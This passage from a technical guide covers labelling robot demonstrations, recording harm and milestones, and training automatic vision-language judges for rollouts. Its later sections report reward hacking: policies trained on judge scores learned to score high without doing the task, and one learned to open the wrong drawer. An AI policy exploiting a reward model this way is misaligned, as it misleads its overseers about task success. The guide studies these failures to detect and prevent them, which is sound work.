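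Later work is less encouraging. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods on simulated tasks with 300 successful demonstrations from operators of mixed skill. In its three main comparisons, training on a selected set did not do significantly better than training on the full set. The table gives results for fitting a square nut over a peg, where training on all 300 demonstrations led to 79.7 percent success.

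| Demonstrations kept | Random choice | Shortest | CUPID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| Half | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| Three quarters | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |

Keeping the shortest demonstrations did about as well as CUPID, whose scoring took 36 hours of graphics-processor time. CUPID reached 82.0 percent, against 79.7 for keeping the shortest. That might be a real gain, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 6.1 points. The effect of keeping short demonstrations is also easy to mismeasure. In an early test, keeping the shortest three quarters seemed to add 10 points. When Xu and colleagues changed how they evaluated the same training runs, including the number of test rollouts, keeping the shortest three quarters lowered the result by 1 point.

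These findings are probably compatible. The Demo-SCORE team deliberately mixed different grasps, and the bin test contained one method that was bound to fail. The 300 demonstrations contain ordinary differences in skill, with no single bad habit to remove. Agia and colleagues also found that removing almost any demonstration made the nut task worse. So a team should look at its failed rollouts before it discards successful demonstrations. If the failures share a method, such as gripping the sleeve by its hem, selection may be worthwhile, but otherwise it is safer to keep every demonstration.

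### What to record besides the label

Demo-SCORE and CUPID need only success labels on rollouts, but most of the other missing information has to come from someone who watched the episode. The main drawback is the time this takes. Checking the last five seconds of 300 recordings takes 25 minutes. Watching all 300 in full at double speed takes up to 8 hours 20 minutes, since each recording can last up to 200 seconds.

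| Signal | What it adds | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm flag: none, minor or severe | Separates clean successes from damaging ones | One button press, but somebody has to watch throughout |
| Milestones | Shows how far a failed attempt got | One mark per stage, after the team has agreed on the stages |
| Retries | Shows fumbling that the robot may copy | A count, and a rule for when a new attempt begins |
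| Reason for failure | Separates a timeout from a shirt on the floor | One choice from a short list, for failures only |
| Corrections | Show what the robot should have done | A skilled teleoperator at the controls throughout |
| Pairwise preferences | Rank episodes that have the same label | Two videos for each answer |
| Written limits | Cover a problem before it happens | A discussion beforehand, and a check for each limit |

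The extra labels don't seem much harder to get right than the outcome label. When *RoboGrade*'s reviewers checked 756 doubtful episodes, they kept the model's first label for harm severity 82.4 percent of the time and for retries 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 73.2 percent for completion. The comparison is slightly biased against completion, since a doubtful completion label was one reason for choosing an episode. Leaving the labelling to a model is riskier. The best of the 11 models that *RoboGrade* tested as judges, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only about a third of the clips with severe harm.

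For the shirt, the milestones could be picking it up, laying it flat, tucking in the sleeves, making the first fold, making the second, and leaving it in the marked square. Under the sample criterion, four episodes might then look like this:

| Episode | Label | Milestones | Harm | Retries | Reason for failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neat fold at 90 seconds | success | 6 of 6 | none | 0 | |
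| Two drops, cup pushed aside, neat fold at 180 seconds | success | 6 of 6 | minor | 2 | |
| Neat fold at 90 seconds, but a cup falls and breaks | failure | 6 of 6 | severe | 0 | object fell |
| Shirt still in a heap at 200 seconds | failure | 1 of 6 | none | 4 | out of time |

The label alone doesn't distinguish the broken cup from the heap. With the full record, the team can see that the third robot folds well and needs to learn to avoid the cup. The team could keep the folding for training and cut only the seconds before the accident. In simulation, Balaji and colleagues removed the moments just before damage instead of whole episodes, and this also made the resulting policies safer.

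Not every team needs all seven signals. The harm flag and the reason for failure seem most worth recording, since each takes one press and prevents a serious misreading. Milestones are worth adding when the robot rarely finishes, as in the jellybean task. Preferences become useful once most folds succeed. Retries could wait until somebody has decided whether they matter, but counting them takes almost no extra effort if somebody is already watching the whole episode for harm.

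### Where each requirement belongs

Requirements that define the finished job belong in the outcome label. The shirt has to be folded, with its collar up, in the right place and within the time limit. A labeler can check these at the end, and a competent robot meets them often enough for the data to include both successes and failures.

Other requirements, such as not breaking things and not hitting people, apply whatever the job is. These are better recorded separately from success, because a single combined score lets the robot trade them for success. Suppose a team scores a policy by its success rate minus w times its harm rate. Policy A succeeds 90 percent of the time and causes harm 10 percent of the time. Policy B succeeds 80 percent of the time and causes harm 2 percent of the time. A wins if w is below 1.25 and B wins if w is above it, so the choice depends on a number that somebody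 may have picked without much thought. The team can avoid this by setting a constraint, such as a harm rate below 3 percent, and comparing success rates only among policies that meet it.

A penalty can still work well in training. Balaji and colleagues subtracted simulated damage from the reward for moving a cup of water, and the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 20 to 100 percent. A team that trains with a penalty should still check the harm rate separately before it uses the policy.

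A few limits can be built into the robot's controller. AgiBot reduced the force used to open a door this way, without anyone having to label attempts as too forceful. When a teleoperator opened the door with stiff control, the arm followed its commanded path regardless of resistance, and the force peaked at 120.5 newtons in a representative attempt. With control that gave way on contact, the force peaked at 34.6 newtons, and the success rate over 30 attempts rose from 83 to 100 percent.

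The remaining requirements depend on circumstances or haven't occurred to anyone yet. For example, a shirt with wet paint on it shouldn't be folded, and *RoboGrade* leaves the question of whether an instruction is appropriate to a separate assessment. No list will cover every case, so a person has to keep watching some of the successes. If 5 percent of them contain a problem that isn't on the list, watching 59 at random gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If 1 percent do, the same chance requires watching 299. The person can then add whatever they find to the criterion or the list of limits.

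### Whether a stricter criterion would be enough

One could object that most of this is unnecessary, because a team that cares about harm can call every harmful episode a failure and keep using one label. That is easy to do and works with every training method that already uses outcome labels. The sample criterion does this with its clause about things falling over, and the collar-up test suggests that a policy can learn an added clause.

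The best evidence for this view comes from Balaji and colleagues. They applied what amounts to a stricter success label, removing every simulated demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95, and trained a policy on the rest. A real robot running this policy had to shelve a cereal box and pour water near a laptop, and it did so safely in 13 of 20 trials. A policy trained on demonstrations that nobody had checked for damage did so safely in 1 of 20, although both policies completed the job about equally often if damage is ignored. The gap is too big to be luck, but some of it may be due to another difference in the training data, because the stricter set also included demonstrations by teleoperators who could see a live display of the damage.

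The approach works poorly when few episodes pass. In *RoboGrade*'s collection, counting only successes without harm or retries would lower the success rate from 58 to about 35 percent, which still leaves plenty to learn from. For GR00T and the microwave door, a no-damage rule would lower it from 92 to 4 percent, and for igniting wood it would leave no successes. A policy practising under such a rule has almost no successes to repeat, and it gets the same failure label whether it never reached the door or opened it too roughly.

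*RoboInF* shows another limit. Its training demonstrations had all passed the strictest possible criterion, so filtering by a stricter label would have removed none of them. Yet the policy shook the bottle correctly in only 2 of 104 tests. Practice with strict labels might have helped, but with so few successes it would have been slow.

So a stricter criterion is often enough when the robot already behaves well much of the time and the team knows what it wants to forbid. This is a reason to train on a strict label, but it is better to record "folded" and "nothing broken" separately, because a program can combine them into the strict label and the team can change the combination later. If the labeler recorded only "failure", somebody has to watch the video again to find out why.

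## Training an automatic judge on the operators' labels

A single training run in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,040 simulated episodes. A person would need 14 hours to label them all at ten seconds each. Many teams now use an *automatic judge* instead, a model that watches an episode and predicts its outcome label.

A judge also lets a team use generated episodes. In *VLAW*, the robot made only 50 real attempts per task in each round, because somebody had to reset the scene and watch the robot every time. A world model then generated videos of 500 more attempts per task, and a judge picked out the successes. After two rounds, the average success rate over five kinds of task had risen from 46 to 87 percent, compared with 75 percent when training used only the successful real attempts.

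An automatic judge saves less work when the rollouts are on a real robot. Liang and colleagues used one to decide when each attempt had succeeded, but a person still had to put the objects back.

### From ten frames to a probability

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) builds an open judge from a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model. The judge receives the task instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. The prompt defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt, so dropping the object or doing the wrong task counts as a failure.

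The model doesn't write an explanation. It gives one score to the word "true" and another to "false", and a formula turns the two scores into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_true − z_false)/T))

Chen set T to 0.9 using held-out validation data. The probability is then 90 percent if "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", and 10 percent if it scores 2 points lower. The full formula also adds about 0.0001 to each score, which makes no practical difference.

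A probability of 0.6 means an estimated 60 percent chance that this finished attempt met the instruction. It doesn't mean that the shirt is 60 percent folded, or that the policy would succeed in six of its next ten attempts.

The estimate's accuracy also depends on the judge's *calibration*. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the episodes it rates at 0.9 are successes. On the robot model that supplied some of its training data, RoboJev's probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. In laboratories new to it, the average difference was about 15 points, and the probabilities were often too low.

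Chen trained the judge on 52,598 episodes, about a fifth of which were community videos labelled by other models. Chen kept those labels only where GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently agreed. The training program also created artificial failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing videos with the wrong instruction. Some of these failures are probably mislabelled, since a shortened video can still show a finished task.

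On one H100 GPU, the judge takes about a quarter of a second per episode. It could label 5,040 episodes in 22 minutes for about a dollar, not counting the cost of handling the video.

### How often judges are right

The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50 percent. The first two rows use ArmnetBench rollouts from a low-cost arm called the SO-101. GPT-6 Astra received only four frames per episode, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

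| Test episodes | Starting model | RoboJev | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 268 from new recording sessions | 88.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| The 80 of these from two tasks left out of robot training | 91.3% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| 459 from new laboratories and robots | 79.4% | 78.2% | 77.8% |

Training on robot episodes improved the judge by 7 points on familiar equipment but did not improve it on unfamiliar equipment. New tasks in a familiar laboratory were also much easier for the judge than a new laboratory. A team that tests its judge only on new tasks in its own laboratory will therefore overestimate how well the judge works in others.

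*FailBench* found the same problem across 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best of its 13 judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77 percent. All five judges that their developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. Two of them output "failure" almost regardless of the video.

Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. None scored above 60 percent on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model whose reasoning the team examined tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't help. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that shows the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points. A majority vote of the three best judges gained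 about 2 points but roughly tripled the cost.

General models newer than those in *FailBench* don't seem to have solved the problem either. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 74 and 79 percent on Chen's episodes from new laboratories when given four frames per episode.

How a team asks a model whether an attempt succeeded can matter more than which model it uses. In PROVE, a method from Lyu and colleagues, the model writes down the conditions for success before it sees how the attempt ended. It drafts them from the instruction, then refines them using pictures of the starting scene and the object and an artificial image of the goal. It then compares the conditions with the final frames. The table compares PROVE with human labels on 6,500 simulated rollouts.

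| Method | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator's built-in checks | 22.3% | 37.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 14.5% | 13.4% | 86.1% |
| PROVE, with a model of 8 billion parameters | 5.8% | 1.2% | 96.8% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol as its model, PROVE's judgments matched people's 96.9 percent of the time, so nearly all the gain came from the method. The conditions help because a model given only the instruction adds made-up requirements, such as closing a cabinet that was already open. The goal image helped only when the model used it to write the conditions. When the model was also given the image to check the result, agreement fell to 90.4 percent, probably because the image shows only one of many acceptable outcomes.

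PROVE agrees with the labels about as well as two people agree with each other, so this test can't show much further improvement. Using PROVE instead of the simulator's checks also changed the ranking of four existing policies, moving the second-place policy to last. Reviewers who didn't know which method gave which label examined all 8,677 disagreements and sided with PROVE in 95 percent of them. However, these results all come from one simulator with three camera views of every ending, and a real folding table may have only one camera.

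### Learning from comparisons

Robometer, the judge built by Liang and colleagues, estimates progress throughout an episode as well as success. In a successful demonstration, the training target for progress rises steadily with time, so the halfway point counts as 50 percent done. That rule doesn't work for a failed attempt, which may go well for a minute and then go wrong.

Training the model to compare videos makes the failed attempts usable. Besides pairs of a success and a failure, the training data includes pairs of videos showing two different tasks, from which the model has to pick the one that matches the instruction. The model also has to rank a successful video above a version in which part of it plays backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. Every video is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use its length as a clue.

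Liang and colleagues tested these ingredients in simulation by having the judge rank attempts at unfamiliar tasks. They scored the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress alone gave 0.63. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.74. Then adding 1,929 failed episodes, the kind teams used to discard, produced a larger gain, to 0.92.

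On a real robot, 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards raised success on a simple task from 20 to 85 percent. With RoboReward, an earlier judge that scores attempts from 1 to 5, success reached only 55 percent, because RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Robometer is weaker on cloth. In a failure-detection test, its F1 score was 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel. F1 combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its alarms that were right.

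Robometer also ranks episodes better than it classifies them as successes or failures. On Chen's episodes from new laboratories, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 82 percent of the time. But when Chen counted every score above 0.5 as a success, Robometer's balanced accuracy was only 60 percent. A badly placed cut-off discards much of the information in the scores.

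### Choosing the threshold

*VLAW* shows the effect of moving the cut-off by comparing its threshold of 0.8 with asking the judge for a plain yes or no, using 40 hand-labelled episodes (22 successes and 18 failures).

| | Plain yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| *Precision*: share of accepted episodes that are successes | 15/23 = 65% | 10/12 = 83% |
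| *Recall*: share of successes accepted | 15/22 = 68% | 10/22 = 45% |

The stricter rule cuts the share of failures among the accepted episodes from 35 to 17 percent, but it also rejects more than half of the successes. That loss is acceptable in *VLAW* because the world model can generate more attempts, but it would be a serious problem for a team with 50 real rollouts and a person resetting the table after each.

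As with human labels, precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. *VLAW*'s starting policy succeeded in 22 percent of its attempts to draw a circle. If the judge made errors at the same rates on that task, its precision would be about 54 percent with the strict rule and about 30 percent with the plain question. These estimates are rough because they rest on 40 episodes.

### What the judge inherits

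A judge learns whatever rule its labels follow. Chen's prompt treats a dropped object as a failure, but some of the training episodes come from RoboArena, where an evaluator could count a lift followed by a drop as a success. The judge may therefore learn an unintended mix of the two rules. If a team's labelers ignored the collar, its judge will learn to ignore it too.

The judge also misses what the operators couldn't see, such as a bunched-up back that no camera recorded. When Chen reviewed 200 community videos, the outcome was too unclear to score in 65 of them. Chen's 93 percent accuracy figure for community videos excludes those, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge would be on an unsorted collection.

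An automatic judge can score well by picking up on how episodes were recorded instead of whether the robot succeeded. Sampling ten evenly spaced frames from each episode hides its length, but the frames can still show the idle ending of a failed ArmnetBench rollout. Some of RoboJev's 7-point gain on that data may come from such clues, though Chen didn't test this.

An automatic judge can be sensitive to how the instruction is worded, a weakness that human labelers mostly don't have. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that models of this kind can give one recording contradictory scores when somebody rephrases the instruction. A team should settle on one wording before it collects any scores.

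### How training finds the judge's mistakes

A policy trained on a judge's scores will repeat the failures that the judge scores too highly. *SOLE-R1* reports that policies rewarded by GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro quickly learned to score high without doing the task.

That sort of failure is fairly easy to notice, because the robot doesn't improve. Luo and colleagues found one that is harder to spot. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's success probability as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. When they used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance.

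They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of attempts before training on Robometer's scores to 24.2 percent after. Success also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 percent, so a team tracking only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Before this, the judge had scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. The figure was 54 percent for wrong-drawer failures alone, barely better than chance.

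The growth of these failures follows from a standard result. If training maximises the score while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point, the best policy changes the chance of each episode like this:

new chance ∝ old chance × e^(score/β)

Any outcome whose average score is above the overall average therefore becomes more common, at least at first. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all episodes combined 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. The table applies the formula with β = 0.5 and assumes that all episodes of the same kind have the same score.

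| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

The real training run ended at about 27 percent successes and 25 percent wrong-drawer failures. Training can reinforce choosing the wrong drawer even if the judge never scores it above choosing the right one, as long as the judge scores it above doing nothing useful, which is what the robot did most of the time.

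An ordinary outcome label would have marked all of these episodes as failures. Luo and colleagues trained a separate success classifier on the simulator's outcome labels, and a policy trained on the classifier's scores improved without opening the wrong drawer more often. They also fixed Robometer's reward without labels. They returned the other drawers to their starting positions in the simulator and scored the new pictures, which works only where a team can redraw the scene.

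Training on a judge's labels can still be worthwhile. Lyu and colleagues used a faster version of PROVE as a reward on 15 simulated tasks. Success rose from 50.2 to 54.6 percent with yes-or-no rewards, and to 56.6 percent when failures earned a little credit for being close. Using the simulator's flawed checks as the reward gave 52.0 percent. But PROVE itself scored the final tests, and the faster version had learned from PROVE's labels, so behavior that both wrongly judged successful would count as improvement. Rewards assigned by people remain the better choice where a team can afford them. *better reward models for robots*, a summary of the RoboReward work, reports that training a real robot with RoboReward's scores led to better performance than training with earlier reward models, but not better than training with rewards assigned by people.

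### Dividing the labels between people and the judge

Before a judge labels training data for a policy, people should label a held-out test set. It should include tasks absent from the judge's training data and, if the team plans to use other robots or camera positions, episodes from those. It should also include rollouts by the current policy, because the judge will have to label that policy's failures. The team can then measure how often the judge mistakes failures for successes and successes for failures, and choose a threshold that suits the cost of a rollout.

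Luo and colleagues propose one more check. A person sorts the current policy's failures by kind, and the team compares the judge's average score for each kind with its average for all episodes. For shirt folding, the kinds might be a heap, a crooked fold, a bunched-up back and the wrong garment. Any kind that scores above the average is likely to become more common during training. If the policy can swap a failure only for certain other outcomes, the team should compare that failure's score with the average for those outcomes instead. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It required 120 to 512 episodes, which a person could label in a day or two.

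Once training starts, the work could be divided as follows. The cut-offs are illustrative.

| Episodes | Who labels them |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's probability below 0.1 | The judge, with a few checked by people |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | People |
| Above 0.9 | The judge, with 100 checked by people in every round |
| Rollouts used to compare the final policies | People |

Episodes that the judge confidently labels as successes need the most checking, because the policy will copy them and because a policy that has learned to exploit the judge will produce high-scoring episodes. The checkers should watch a random sample of these without seeing the judge's scores. They can record harm at the same time, since models still miss most severe cases. The few confident failures are also worth watching, in case the robot has found a good new way to fold that the judge doesn't recognise.

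The team should decide beforehand what result will make it return to human labels. Suppose that 3 percent of the judge's confident successes were wrong in the first test. The team could stop using the judge if people find eight or more errors among the 100 confident successes they check each round. If the true error rate is still 3 percent, chance alone will produce that many errors in about one round in a hundred. If the rate has risen to 10 percent, a single check will reach that threshold about 79 percent of the time, and at least one of two consecutive checks will reach it about 96 percent of the time.

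A new camera position, kind of garment or success criterion should prompt the team to return to human labels without waiting for an audit. The team should do the same if the judge's success rate keeps rising while the rate based on people's labels has stalled. People then label the whole next round, and the team retrains the judge on those labels, including the failures it had mistaken for successes. The team uses the judge again only after it passes the original checks on fresh episodes. The team should also recheck the judge's confident successes from the last round before the switch to human labels and remove the false ones, or the next policy will keep copying them.
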